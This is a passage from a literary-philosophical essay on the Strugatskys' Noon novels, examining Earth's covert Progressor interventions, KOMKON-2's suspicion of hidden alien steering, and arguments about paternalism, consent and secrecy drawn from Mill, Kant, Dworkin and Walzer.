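Before all this, while Maxim is trying to recruit the mutants, he meets one of their wise men, known as the Sorcerer, who is the novel's harshest critic of good intentions. The Sorcerer thinks Maxim has a pampered conscience that moans at the least discomfort, and that his reason hurries to obey it instead of telling it to be quiet. Maxim therefore looks for whatever would relieve his conscience and mistakes it for what would be good for the mass of the people.

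The Sorcerer argues that the social order has its own laws. It rests on what great numbers of people want and changes only when their wants do. Conscience can set ideals, but people who pursue them coolly will find that the means do not fit the ideals, and will have to stretch their consciences a little. He expects Maxim to say that people where he comes from cannot live with a guilty conscience, and replies that in that case they should stop living.

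The Sorcerer's description fits Maxim rather well. Maxim finds the towers unbearable, and when he destroys them he understands his own horror of them much better than he understands the food supply. The description also fits Sikorski, who has kept his mind cool and stretched his conscience until he can serve in a government that shoots people for having headaches. The Sorcerer would apparently prefer Sikorski, but he doesn't say how to tell when a person has stretched his conscience so far that he is no longer working for the ideal.

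His claim about the masses also doesn't account for the towers. If an order changes only when people's wants change, an order that produces those wants by radio can last as long as the equipment works. Anyone who accepts his theory therefore has a reason to destroy the Centre, because the process he describes cannot begin until then, but no reason to expect that people will want anything better afterwards.

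The Russian philosopher Boris Mezhuev quotes this speech in an essay on the novel's ideology and finds in it the central contradiction of the Progressors' work. He calls his essay a tale of enlightened authoritarianism, meaning rule by reformers who answer to nobody. He sees Maxim and Sikorski as opposite types of Progressor, Maxim an accidental revolutionary and Sikorski a professional who slowly improves a tyranny from inside.

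The label suits Sikorski because he has no mandate from the people of Saraksh, works through their dictatorship, and expects to do more good from an office in the capital than the underground could do with bombs. The label is also a useful corrective to Šindelář, since a reader who hears only that Maxim wins morally may forget that Sikorski is the one with a programme against hunger, disease and war.

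Still, the story does not make a strong case for enlightened authoritarianism. Sikorski's reforms depend on one man's position, and they collapse in an afternoon because he could not tell even another person from Earth about them. Mezhuev himself thinks the brothers were pessimistic about speeding up a society's development from outside. Their later plans for Maxim suggest that they did not simply take his side either. They discussed a sequel, "White Ferz" (the Russian name for the chess queen), in which Maxim would have become a Progressor and worked his way into the heart of the Island Empire. He would have had to do the same kind of work as Sikorski, whose plan he had destroyed. After Arkady's death, Boris could not bring himself to write the book alone.

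### A soldier who wants to go home

In "The Kid from Hell", one teenager has to live directly with the effects of Earth's help. Gag is a cadet in the Fighting Cats, an elite unit of the Alai Duchy, which is at war with an empire on the planet Giganda. According to the summary on Bookmate, an online library, enemy tanks nearly kill him in the first chapter. A Progressor, Kornei Yashmaa, takes him to Earth, where doctors save his life. An army with tanks belongs in the twentieth century, though Šindelář places Giganda in the early Middle Ages.

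Kornei takes Gag into his house and tries to help him settle. Gag thinks that Earth is a set and that his own army is testing him as part of an officer's psychological training. This is a sensible guess given what he knows. Officers often lie to cadets for the sake of an exercise, but he has never seen strangers cross space to heal a wounded soldier and ask nothing in return. The guess is also hard to disprove, because anything Kornei shows him could be part of the test. Kornei eventually convinces him that Earth is real, but Gag still does not like it.

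Gag spends much of his time drilling Kornei's robot, Dramba, teaching it to answer like a soldier and having it dig trenches in the grounds. Taran points out that when Dramba explains whom it would obey if Gag and Kornei gave it contradictory orders, it chooses Kornei, because Kornei sees, knows and understands more and can do more. For Taran, this is how rank works throughout these novels, where the wiser and more responsible person is in charge. Earth's people don't find this humiliating, since any of them can learn. But Gag has just lost everything that gave him rank, and he is now at the bottom of an order in which even the servants know he is ignorant.

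Dang, another young man from Alai, is on Earth too. His father, an ichthyologist, is dead, and a bomb killed his mother. He feels closer to the people of Earth than to his own, and hates Gag as the embodiment of everything that ruined his country. Gag cannot understand why. Dang's case shows that someone from Giganda can be happy on Earth, so Gag's origins alone don't explain his unhappiness. Earth offers Dang something like the family and peaceful life he lost, but Gag has lost his comrades and his cause, and Earth has no use for his skill as a soldier.

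Kornei finds one use for Gag's knowledge of Alai when he plans to rescue an Alaian mathematician whose work is as advanced as Earth's and in some ways more so. Gag advises him on the operation, which is the closest they come to working together. Gag can contribute because Kornei needs his knowledge of Alai here, instead of trying to rid him of its influence.

Meanwhile, Earth's agents end the war on Giganda. Kornei sees this as a triumph, but to Gag it means that strangers have settled the cause his friends burned to death for, and that they never needed his side to win. He has Dramba help him make an automatic weapon, then uses it to force Kornei to send him home. The book ends with Gag on a muddy road in the rain, amid the postwar wreckage, where a doctor is trying to get a truckload of vaccine to a city with an epidemic. Gag helps push the truck out of the mud and thinks that he is home.

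### What counts as success for Gag?

Šindelář thinks the attempt fails. He says Earth wanted to influence Gag's society by educating him, but the war draws Gag back in, and only his occasional sympathy sets him apart from the others. This reading is too gloomy about the ending, since the war is over and Gag is helping to deliver vaccine. It may also give Earth too much credit, because the novel leaves open whether Gag would have pushed the truck before he met Kornei.

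Gag's rescue is the easiest part to defend. The dying boy cannot say whether he wants help, almost anyone in his place would want to live, and he can still reject everything else Earth offers. Kornei has less excuse for re-educating him, because by then Gag is awake and says clearly that he does not want it.

Kornei might reply that Gag's refusal reflects his instructors more than Gag himself, because a military school had trained him from childhood to want war. There is some truth in this, but if Gag had come round and thanked Kornei, his thanks would have partly reflected Kornei's methods too. A helper can never learn that he was wrong if he accepts only the opinions that his own teaching has produced.

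A fairer test would be what Gag can do once Earth has helped him. He can argue with Kornei, refuse, and go back to Giganda. He doesn't feel sure he can go back until he has built a gun, which suggests that Kornei had not made it clear he was free to leave. Even so, he goes home alive, with his loyalties more or less intact, and chooses for himself what to do there. He might call that a success, though he probably wouldn't be grateful to Earth for it.

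Gag's reaction is less useful for judging the peace. Soldiers and civilians on both sides are alive because of the peace, and a great many of them would have said they wanted the killing to stop if anyone had asked. Gag's grief for his cause weighs little against that. But these people did not make the peace and may not know who did, so they have had no practice in keeping it. Earth counts the end of the fighting as a success, but that same week the doctor on the road is still facing mud, plague and a truck that will not move.

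Earth can count Giganda as the best result of the three and Saula as the most useless. In all three cases the locals suffer most of the harm, whether the people from Earth hide or show themselves and whether or not they have a plan.

| Novel and intervention | Open or covert | Planned or improvised | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Escape Attempt": gifts and an attack on the machines | Open, though the locals have no idea who the visitors are | Improvised | The prisoners, who fight over the gifts and remain in the camp |
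| "The Inhabited Island": Sikorski's slow reforms | Covert | Planned over years | Everyone who lives under the signal while he prepares |
| "The Inhabited Island": Maxim's destruction of the Centre | Covert | Improvised, after two abandoned plans | People who fall ill without the signal, and anyone the famine or the invasion reaches |
| "The Kid from Hell": the end of the war | Covert | Planned | People on Giganda, who gain a peace and have to cope with the disorder after it |
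| "The Kid from Hell": Gag's re-education | Open to Gag | Planned around a chance rescue | Gag, and to a small extent Kornei, who loses him |

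## When Earth suspects that it is being steered

In "The Waves Extinguish the Wind", Maxim Kammerer heads KOMKON-2's Department of Unusual Events at the end of the 22nd century and suspects that the Wanderers are working as Progressors among humans. As a young man he blew up the Centre on Saraksh, and now he has to stop strangers from interfering in the same way on Earth.

The novel is a file of reports, letters and transcripts that Maxim, now eighty-nine, has compiled and linked with his own memories. It first came out in English as *The Time Wanderers*, which Kirkus Reviews called a docudrama. Much of the file concerns Maxim's best investigator, Toivo Glumov, who spent three years as a Progressor and came to hate the work.

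Taran notes that Toivo's mother was the first love of Lev Abalkin, the runaway Progressor of "Beetle in the Anthill". In that novel Sikorski, who had come home from Saraksh to run KOMKON-2, shot Abalkin dead because he feared, without proof, that the Wanderers had programmed him. People now call an obsessive fear of the Wanderers "Sikorski syndrome", so Maxim and Toivo have to argue their case to colleagues who are inclined to laugh at it.

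### What a hidden helper would have to do

Maxim and Toivo start from what they know about a Progressor's job. He has to assess a society, decide what to change, and pick people who can change it. He also has to remove whatever stands in their way, without anyone asking where he comes from. This work leaves traces, like the overly pure gold that helped Don Reba see through Rumata. KOMKON-2 is trying to expose Progressors on Earth, roughly as Reba did in Arkanar.

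The Wanderers are harder to catch this way because nobody knows what they want. Earth has no famine or tyranny for them to end, so an investigator cannot guess their aims by looking for the worst problem. Maxim, who works for the security service KOMKON-2, sends his data to one of its harshest critics, Isaac Bromberg, an elderly scholar who has spent much of his life fighting official secrecy. By Taran's account, Bromberg is the only person on Earth who sees that the World Council and KOMKON-2 have made repressive decisions on humane pretexts, such as protecting someone's privacy.

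Bromberg replies with a theory of where intelligent life is heading. He thinks every intelligent species starts out divided and hostile, and gradually becomes friendly, cultured and united. Earth has reached that stage, and can now either settle into contentment or plan its own further evolution, which ends in a union of minds he calls the Monocosm. If the Wanderers have taken the second path and want to help others along it, they will look for the humans who are ready. Most people won't be, so the Wanderers would need to test people, select a few and prepare them, presumably in secret.

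Bromberg infers from this that people on Earth would notice signs such as mass phobias, new messianic teachings, sudden talents and unexplained disappearances. He dies days later, in circumstances Kirkus Reviews describes as mysterious, so Maxim can no longer ask him what would count against the theory.

Maxim fears that, if Bromberg is right, the Wanderers, an alien civilization, would divide humanity into two unequal parts by a standard that humans do not know, and the smaller part would leave the larger behind forever. The Wanderers could do this without wishing anyone harm, and might regard it as the greatest gift they have.

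### Phobias, monsters and a short visit

Strange things do happen in *The Time Wanderers*. Passengers on one type of starship have nightmares about floating helpless in empty space, while a few people have a similar dream and enjoy it. Ordinary people turn into geniuses. According to TV Tropes' page on the novel, the inhabitants of the village of Little Pesha meet artificial creatures that most humans, but not all, find unbearable. The Sorcerer, the mutant who lectured Maxim about conscience, visits Earth and leaves within a day.

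Toivo can fit all this into Bromberg's scheme. The dreams and the creatures would be tests that separate a small group from everyone else, and the new geniuses would be people who had passed. The Sorcerer, whose senses are not quite human, might have noticed something on Earth that its inhabitants miss. In its review of *The Time Wanderers*, Publishers Weekly calls the Wanderers the only theory that begins to explain these oddities.

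But each of them also has a harmless explanation. Space travel has always frightened some people and delighted others. Artificial organisms can escape from a laboratory, and people vary in what disgusts them. A talent may go unnoticed until middle age, and a visitor from Saraksh may simply dislike Earth. Earth also has about ten billion people, so an experience that happens to one person in a hundred million each year will happen to about a hundred of them. A department that collects unusual events from the whole planet will therefore always have many to record.

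The Wanderer theory has the advantage that one cause would explain every event, whereas the harmless explanations are all different. This matters only if the events are related. Toivo chose them because they looked like the work of a hidden helper, so it is not very surprising that a hidden helper would explain them.

### How much is a fulfilled prediction worth?

Investigators can test the forecast in Bromberg's list only against new cases, because he drew it up after reading Maxim's data. Phobias that were already in the file cannot confirm a theory designed to account for them.

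Even a new case counts for little if it would probably have happened anyway. Write W for the hypothesis that the Wanderers are at work and E for an event that Bromberg predicted. The rule for changing one's mind in the light of E is

odds of W after E = odds of W before E × P(E if W) / P(E if not W).

Suppose Maxim initially gives W one chance in a thousand, and three of Bromberg's predictions then come true. Suppose also that all three were certain to come true if the Wanderers were at work, and were independent of one another if they were not. If each had an even chance of coming true without the Wanderers, the odds of W rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and W is still less than 1 per cent likely. If each had only one chance in ten without them, the odds rise a thousandfold and W becomes about as likely as not.

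To judge whether suspicious events are evidence of steering, KOMKON-2 would need to know how often they happen on an Earth that nobody is steering, and it has no such Earth to observe. It can consult the records of earlier centuries, but the Wanderers are very old and could have been steering Earth then too. Arkanar wouldn't be a useful comparison, because Earth is steering it.

Refuting the hypothesis is even harder, because Toivo can treat any traces he finds as evidence of the Wanderers and explain a lack of traces by saying that they hide well. But if finding traces makes W more likely, failing to find them must make it less likely. Suppose a thorough search would turn up something suspicious half the time if the Wanderers were on Earth, and a tenth of the time if they were not. An empty search would then multiply the odds of W by 0.5/0.9, cutting them by nearly half, and a few independent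 searches of this kind would more or less settle whether W is true.

Before searching for signs of the Wanderers, an investigator has to decide how good they are at hiding. Toivo has little basis for an estimate, and a supercivilization might hide perfectly. If it does, he can learn nothing from an empty search, or from a strange event, since perfect agents would not have left it for him to find. A suspicious person is tempted to assume perfect concealment when a search fails and carelessness when it succeeds, which makes the hypothesis impossible to refute and also worthless.

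The culprits turn out to be the Ludens, people born human but with latent powers far beyond the ordinary, who have been secretly testing others. Toivo himself, it emerges, could be one of them. The investigators were right that somebody was secretly experimenting on humanity but wrong about who. They had considered only the Wanderers and coincidence, so every clue that made coincidence less likely seemed to point to the Wanderers. Someone determined to blame the Wanderers could still say that they planted the powers in the first place, and Maxim would have trouble proving otherwise.

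### Toivo's confession

Toivo's hatred of the Wanderers does not depend on his evidence. He explains it to his wife, Asya, who cannot see why he always expects the worst. She suggests that the Wanderers may want to do good, and that good is always good.

Toivo tells her that she knows this is untrue. He says that in his three years as a Progressor he brought people nothing but good, and they hated him, as they had every right to. The gods had come uninvited, forced their way in and begun doing the kind of good that Asya has just praised. They worked in secret because they expected ordinary people either to misunderstand their purposes or to understand and reject them.

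To explain the last point, he says that a feudal slave in Arkanar would not understand what communism is, while a clever townsman three hundred years later would understand it and recoil in horror.

Turning to Earth, he admits that he cannot imagine what the Wanderers might be offering, so the comparison with Arkanar gives him no idea of their plans. He knows only that they have come uninvited and in secret. He concludes that they came uninvited because they think they know better than humans what humans need, and in secret because they expect humans to misunderstand or reject their aims. He doesn't want that, and he feels no need to give a further reason.

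Toivo is wrong to be so sure that the Wanderers have come, but his argument is otherwise careful. He does not assume that they are cruel or even mistaken. He would object even if Asya proved to him that their plan would make everyone happier, because nobody had asked people whether they wanted it.

The townsman is the more damaging of his two examples. A Progressor can tell himself that the slave would agree if he were educated, and that steering him now only anticipates his consent. He cannot say this about the townsman, who is educated and still refuses. If Earth keeps steering the townsman secretly, it does so knowing that he would object.

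Toivo goes too far when he treats secrecy as proof that the helper expects a refusal. Rumata had other reasons to hide. Reba would have tried to use his powers, and the hope of his help made Arata hold back in battle. A helper might therefore hide from people who would gladly accept him. Still, most of Earth's agents do not seem to be hiding from such people. The Institute never asked anyone in Arkanar whether they wanted to become communists, and it had good reason to fear that they would say no.

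It is also unlikely that everybody hated Toivo for the reason he gives. If his cover held, the people around him did not know that he was a god or that he had a programme for them. They could have hated him as the meddling official or arrogant nobleman he was pretending to be. His statement that they were within their rights is easier to accept as a judgement on himself than as a report of what they thought.

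### Gorbovsky on grief

Leonid Gorbovsky, an old starship captain who appears in many of the novels and is now one of Earth's most respected people, explains Progressorship as grief over one's own past. People on Earth remember their wars, camps and burnings, and cannot undo them. When they find the same things happening on another planet, they try to stop them.

This fits the agents in the earlier novels well. Rumata sees twentieth-century fascism in Arkanar. Saul, who escaped from a camp, opens fire on the machines outside another one. It also explains why Earth interferes only with human or near-human civilizations, since people can hardly see their own past in a species that has nothing in common with them.

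Toivo might feel that Gorbovsky judges the Progressors too leniently, because people naturally forgive the grieving. But grief is a questionable guide to helping strangers. A person who is trying to repair his own history may notice only what resembles it and misread the rest. He may also find it hard to stop when the people he is helping have had enough, because he is really trying to console someone else. This is close to the Sorcerer's complaint about Maxim's conscience. Neither criticism shows that the help does no good, since a woman who becomes a doctor because her brother died of a fever can still cure fevers.

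Gorbovsky's account also weakens the case against the Wanderers. KOMKON-2 supposes that a civilization as far above Earth as Earth is above Arkanar would send Progressors, because Earth does. But if humans do so out of grief, the Wanderers would have the same reason only if they had a terrible past, remembered it and recognized it in twenty-second-century Earth, where most of the terrible things have stopped. Bromberg gives them a different motive, the wish to share their next stage of evolution. But he had no evidence about their motives, and the only civilization Maxim knows to practise Progressorship is his own.

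### The argument from symmetry

Earth sends Progressors to other planets and maintains a security service to make sure nobody sends any to Earth. The objection to this can be stated as an argument.

1. Earth holds that it may secretly steer other societies for their own good.
2. Earth holds that nobody may secretly steer Earth, even for its own good.
3. Earth's position differs from that of the societies it steers in no way that would justify treating them differently.
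4. Earth therefore has to give up one of the two beliefs.

The conclusion doesn't settle which belief to give up. Asya could consistently keep the first and drop the second. If good is always good, she should welcome the Wanderers. The argument works against people who want both the Progressor service and KOMKON-2, as most of Earth's leaders seem to.

They can reply by rejecting the third step, and an obvious argument for doing so is that Earth's good will is real and the Wanderers' is doubtful. On this view, people on Earth are uneasy because they fear a hidden enemy, and their unease shows nothing about whether it is right to help Arkanar.

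This is partly true. Much of KOMKON-2's fear is fear of harm, and a reliable assurance that the Wanderers were kind would remove a good deal of it. But the people of Arkanar have no assurance about Earth either, not even the kind that a fireman's uniform gives. They have never heard of the Institute, and if they discovered it, they would find agents with false names, an unlimited supply of gold and a plan for the next several centuries. Earth knows that it means well, and the Wanderers presumably know their own intentions, but the people affected cannot check in either case.

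Earth's doubt comes from the secrecy. People learn whether a helper means well by questioning him, watching what he does and seeing how he reacts when they refuse his help. Publishers Weekly describes the Progressors' help as something the recipients never requested but cannot refuse, and if they don't know about it, they cannot examine it either. Earth's distrust of hidden helpers therefore doesn't show that its own case is different, because Earth puts everyone it helps in the same position.

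Toivo's objection would survive proof of the Wanderers' kindness. If an honest witness assured Earth that the Wanderers were benevolent and that their selection would hurt nobody, many people would be reassured. Some would still not want strangers to decide which of their children should belong to a new species, even though they understood the facts. Their discomfort would show that they have a reason to object besides fear of bad intentions. It would not prove that such steering is wrong, since people can resent things that are good for them.

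A better reply for Earth's leaders is that Arkanar needs help and Earth does not. Reba's victims were being tortured and burned. It is reasonable and consistent to want a stranger to break down your door when your house is on fire but to stay out when you are having dinner. The fair comparison is with what the people of Earth would have wanted when they were in Arkanar's position. Saul, starving in a Nazi camp, would hardly have questioned the authority of anyone who opened the gate.

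This reply justifies rescuing Budakh, and perhaps stopping a war, but it gives much weaker support to a programme that guides a kingdom through absolutism and capitalism to communism. It also lets the helper decide who is in need. Earth would say that Budakh accepted Arkanar's hierarchy only because he was used to it. The Wanderers might say the same about humans, who still have separate minds, grow old and die, and think this is a good life.

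Another difference is that Earth's agents are human and their ancestors lived under feudalism, so they have some idea of what people in Arkanar suffer and enjoy. Nobody knows whether the Wanderers understand humans at all, so Earth has more reason to fear them than Arkanar has to fear Earth. But the agents' understanding is limited, since the Institute's historians badly misjudged Reba, and the people of Arkanar cannot know that these strangers understand them.

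So the argument supports a narrower condemnation than Toivo's. It allows rescue in an emergency, and it allows steering by anyone who is willing to be steered in turn. It applies most strongly to the long-term project, whose defenders have to explain why they ignore the townsman's refusal when they give so much weight to their own. They also have to explain why KOMKON-2 investigates a threat to all of humanity without telling the public, presumably for the public's own good.

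### A world too good to be natural

The brothers meant to develop the suspicion further in "White Ferz" (also known as "The White Queen"), the unwritten sequel about Maxim's mission to the Island Empire. Boris Strugatsky later described what Maxim would have found there.

The Empire consists of three rings. The outermost holds the violent and cruel, whom the Empire uses to fight the rest of the planet. Ordinary people live in the middle ring. At the centre, Maxim would have found a warm, safe and creative society of gifted and friendly people, much like his own Earth. Everyone born in the Empire ends up in the ring that suits his character, because the others push him out, gently if possible.

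At the end, Maxim tells one of the Empire's inhabitants about Earth. The man does not believe that a world could come to be arranged that way, and says that somebody must have made it up. He is afraid that Maxim lives in a world that someone invented before Maxim was born, without consulting him, and that Maxim has no idea of it.

The islander's remark is literally true, since the Strugatskys invented Maxim's Earth. Boris said the remark was to close Maxim's biography and the whole Noon cycle, and he wondered whether it would have been an epitaph for their view of the world or a verdict on it. Within the story, it is also a hypothesis about Earth, with the same weakness as KOMKON-2's. The staff of Maxim's department know how Progressors work, so they attribute strange events to Progressors. The islander comes from a society that sorts its people by design, and when he hears of a happy society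 he assumes that someone designed it. But a society might also become decent slowly, through many people's efforts, and look designed to a visitor who had missed the process.

But the islander has noticed a real gap, since the brothers never explained how Earth's schools produce such good people. If a visitor asked how Earth had done what no other society has, Maxim could say little. KOMKON-2 could not help him either, because its investigators look for departures from normal life. If someone had designed normal life itself, the investigators would have no unusual events to examine.

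## Paternalism, consent and secrecy: the case for and against

The islander in the unwritten sequel fears that somebody arranged Maxim's world without consulting him. Philosophers discuss such complaints under the heading of paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Suber (1999) traces the word to the Latin for "father" and explains it as acting for another person's good without their consent, as parents do for children.

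The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if he

1. interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. does so without the other's consent, and
3. does so only because he believes it will improve the other's welfare or promote the other's interests, values or good.

The second condition doesn't require a protest, since a person who doesn't know what someone is doing to him neither consents nor refuses. Interference can also consist of lying to him or withholding information he has a right to, so an agent can be paternalistic without giving orders.

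By these conditions, Rumata did not treat the poet Tsuren paternalistically, because Tsuren agreed to emigrate. When Rumata got the astronomer Bagir out of a dungeon, he interfered only with the jailers, who were harming Bagir against his will. Dworkin would class this with stopping a factory from polluting the air, which is not paternalism because the people who breathe the air have not agreed to the harm. The agents drugged Budakh for their own convenience, not for his good, so this deception does not meet the third condition for paternalism, and they have to defend it differently. But sending him to safety without asking him is paternalism.

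Dworkin calls paternalists weak if they correct only mistakes about means, and strong if they also overrule people's ends. A weak paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man thinks he will float, but not if he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important. An agent who stops a villager from drinking at a foul well is a weak paternalist. The Institute's long-term programme is strong paternalism wherever it affects people like Toivo Glumov's townsman, who would understand communism and still not want it. The plan to use satellites to make people love knowledge would be moral paternalism, which aims to improve people's characters rather than their health or comfort.

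Most objections to real interventions do not apply to Earth. McMahan writes in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that states usually intervene for their own interests, and that their interventions tend to be unjust, brutal and exploitative. Earth wants nothing from Arkanar and forbids its agents to kill. The remaining questions are whether Earth's help does good, whether anyone consented to it, and whether Earth may hide it.

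The novels tend to raise the questions of paternalism, consent and secrecy together, but the answers can differ. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates the objection that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Secrecy and consent are also separate questions. Patients in a drug trial may agree beforehand that nobody will tell them who gets the placebo, while a conqueror may announce his plans for a country that has not agreed to them.

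### The duty to rescue

The first argument for interfering is that people are dying. Šindelář says that for every life the agents in Arkanar save, the regime destroys dozens or even hundreds. The agents could save more by using force, so the Institute must justify its restraint as well as its actions.

Mill is famous for opposing interference, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argues that people can also do evil by failing to act. Society may compel a person to save a life, or to protect the defenceless from mistreatment, when this is obviously his duty. Mill thinks holding people responsible for evils they did not prevent should be the exception, but some cases are clear and grave enough to justify it. When nobody can hold a person to account, Mill says he should judge himself more strictly.

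Rumata is in this position because nobody in Arkanar can ask him about the prisoners he leaves in Reba's tower. On Mill's view, he would have to rescue Budakh and Bagir if he could do it without causing a greater evil. It would also be hard, on that view, to condemn Orlovsky for trying to save the eighteen women, though one could ask whether he had any real chance of success. But a duty to pull a man out of a river doesn't include choosing where he lives afterwards, so the Institute needs another argument for guiding the whole kingdom.

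### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

Mill's general rule is that a society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and never just for his own good. In his older article called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments behind this rule. The utilitarian one supports only a presumption against interfering, while the other rests on the absolute value of free choice.

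Mill's rule does not apply to children or to "backward states of society", which he compares to childhood. He writes that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if the despot aims to improve them and succeeds. The exception ends once people can improve through free and equal discussion. Until then, he thinks the best they can hope for is a ruler like Charlemagne or the Mughal emperor Akbar.

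If Mill's argument for despotism applied to Arkanar, Rumata could do far more than the Institute allows. He could seize the throne and force reforms on the kingdom, as Tafnat tried to do elsewhere. But Mill justifies despotism only if it succeeds, and an agent has to decide before he can know whether it will. Tafnat had good intentions and the right training, and he still failed.

Arkanar also seems capable of discussion. Over dinner, Budakh proposes seven ways to improve the world and drops each one when he hears an objection. Reba would probably not hang everyone who can read if reading and argument could change nothing. Mill could answer that a few scholars do not make a society ready for liberty. But a ruler who wanted to prepare it would still protect the scholars and open schools, and he would have to give up control as his subjects learned to argue with him.

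Mill's exception, which allows compelling people for their own improvement, does not justify the Progressors' disguise. Charlemagne's subjects knew who ruled them, even if they could do little about it. Even if there is a right to compel people for their improvement, it does not obviously include a right to deceive them.

### Freedom from other people's hands

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, published the same year, Mill asked whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers, and answered that as a general rule it may not. He thought the only real test of a people's readiness for free institutions was whether enough of them to win would face labour and danger for their freedom. If they lack the will to take it from their own oppressors, he argued, liberty given by others "will have nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or group of conspirators will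 soon abolish their free institutions or reduce them to empty forms.

Mill acknowledged the objection that slaves cannot learn the virtues of free people until they are free. He said this would be conclusive if outsiders could really give them freedom. But he thought people learn these virtues best in the struggle for freedom, because they become attached to what they have fought and made sacrifices for.

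While Reba rules through the Greys, Mill would therefore allow Rumata to give Arata little more than moral support, and even the gold would be doubtful. But Mill makes an exception for a people fighting a foreign power, or a native tyrant kept in place by foreign arms, because such a people may love freedom and still be unable to defeat a much stronger army. The Holy Order came to Arkanar by ship, and Reba now depends on its soldiers. If the Order counts as a foreign power, Mill's exception applies from the night of the coup, so Arata has a case for requesting lightning the next day that he did not have a week earlier.

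Mill would still limit what Rumata could do. He wants the outsider to restore a balance that another outsider has upset, so Rumata might drive off the Order's troops and then leave Arata and the barons to settle the matter themselves. Rumata could not help Arata exterminate the lords. He also could not use Earth's weapons to sustain a new republic, because Mill counts every government that depends on foreign support as foreign.

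Arata's revolts are evidence against Mill's test. The rebels faced labour and danger for their freedom but often lost to better-armed men, so the test measures military strength as well as love of liberty. Mill is more convincing about what happens after a victory, since Arata's peasants stopped marching as soon as they had land to divide.

However, Mill meant this rule for "civilized" peoples, like those of Christian Europe. In another part of the essay, reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he says that barbarians cannot be relied on to keep rules in return, and that foreign conquest may well benefit them. He thinks they have no rights as a nation except to treatment that will fit them to become one as soon as possible. But he says "the universal rules of morality between man and man" still protect them, so as individuals they have a right not to be treated cruelly or, presumably,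 lied to.

Rumata could therefore get opposite instructions from Mill depending on whether he called Arkanar civilized or barbarous, and Mill leaves that choice to the intervener. The English politician Richard Cobden avoids this problem in *Nonintervention*, where he says that no state may interfere by force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, even to benefit it. But his rule forbids only force, so the Institute could accept it and continue to use false names and gold.

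### Kant on fathers and higher beings

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), objects to paternal rule even when it works. He imagines a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats children who cannot tell what is good for them. The ruler decides how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects have no rights. People disagree about what happiness is, so each must be free to look for it in his own way, as long as he leaves others the same freedom.

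On Kant's view, it would be wrong for Rumata to become Arkanar's good king or for the Institute to become the kingdom's hidden guardian. Mill's requirement that the despot succeed would be irrelevant to Kant, because a paternal ruler who made everyone in Arkanar happy would still have taken away their right to decide what their happiness was.

Kant also imagines the most exalted being in the world after God, "a great Aeon", in a note to *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, in Ian Johnston's translation of 2012). He sees no reason why, if he and the Aeon both do their duty, only he should have to obey and only the Aeon should command. Rumata's machines and medicine make him something like an Aeon to Arata. With them he can do more for Arata, and perhaps ought to, but they give him no authority over Arata.

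In the same essay, Kant says that no state may interfere by force in another's constitution and government, unless the other has already split into two parts that each claim the whole. Helping one side is then not interference, because there is only anarchy. Arata's last army would probably not count as such a part, since it has broken up. Kant also forbids states at war to use assassins or poisoners or to incite treason, because these methods destroy the trust that any later peace depends on. Earth is not even at war with Arkanar, so Kant would reject Kondor's belated view that Rumata should have killed Reba.

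These rules allow Rumata to do very little during a massacre. Kant says anyone who wants to enjoy the feeling of doing good must first be sure he has not violated anyone's rights. But the people in Reba's tower have rights too, and Kant does not explain in these rules who should defend those rights when the people's own ruler is the killer.

### Walzer's exception for massacre

The American political theorist Michael Walzer, who shares Mill's respect for self-determination, fills this gap. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he defends the state as the arena in which a people determines its own affairs, and says foreign armies must stay out of it. His rule is meant to protect the political community underneath the state, not men like Reba.

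In "Just and Unjust Wars" (1977), Walzer accepts armed intervention against acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*). He does not require people facing massacre to prove their love of liberty by fighting first. His essay *The politics of rescue* (1995) allows intervention when cruelty is extreme and no local force seems able to end it, but only to stop the cruelty, not to bring democracy, economic justice or any other arrangement the rescuers would like to see in someone else's country.

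The murder of everyone who can read, and then the Order's slaughter in the city, surely meet this standard. Walzer would allow Earth to stop the killing openly and by force, perhaps with the sleeping gas it used on the city only after Rumata had begun killing, but not to lead Arkanar towards communism, even gently. The Institute does nearly the opposite, forbidding its agents to stop a massacre by force while they work patiently to shape the kingdom's future.

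Kondor could object that a rescue does not end when the killing stops, because somebody has to govern the city afterwards, and the Order may return if Earth leaves at once. This makes Walzer's limit hard to observe in practice, but the limit still gives the rescuers a purpose they can state in advance and complete, which the Institute's programme lacks.

Walzer writes about armies, but his reasoning also applies to the 250 historians. If foreign soldiers have to stay out because they would decide matters that the local people should decide for themselves, foreign historians who secretly do the same have no better claim to be there.

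### The publicity test

None of these arguments against intervention depends on its being secret. Kant treats secrecy separately in the second appendix to *On Perpetual Peace*. Where other people's rights are involved, he writes, "every action whose maxim is not compatible with publicity is unjust". A maxim is the principle a person acts on. To test it, the person imagines announcing it and asks whether the announcement would defeat their purpose by turning everyone against them. If it would, Kant thinks the only possible reason for the opposition is that the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

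Suppose Rumata's maxim is to hide innocent people from Reba, the minister who wants to kill them. He has to conceal each hiding place, but he could announce the maxim without ruining the work. Reba would be furious, and the people in danger would be glad to hear it. Now suppose the maxim is to arrange the affairs of kings and guilds so that their descendants will live under communism. If the Institute announced this, the king, the barons, the priests and the merchants would try to stop it, and the peasants might well join them.

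Kant warns that a plan that passes his publicity test may still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans. The Greys say openly that anyone who can read should hang. Earth could likewise announce from orbit that it planned to remake Arkanar, and nobody there could prevent it.

Kant holds that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it has to be kept secret to succeed. He concludes that rebellion is always unjust, because rebels have to hide their intentions while a ruler can publicly threaten them with death. The rebel leader Arata would therefore be wrong to rise against any tyrant strong enough to force him into secrecy. This is hard to accept, and it suggests that people sometimes hide because their opponents are dangerous rather than because their cause is bad. The need for secrecy is better treated as a reason for suspicion, which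 the person hiding then has to answer.

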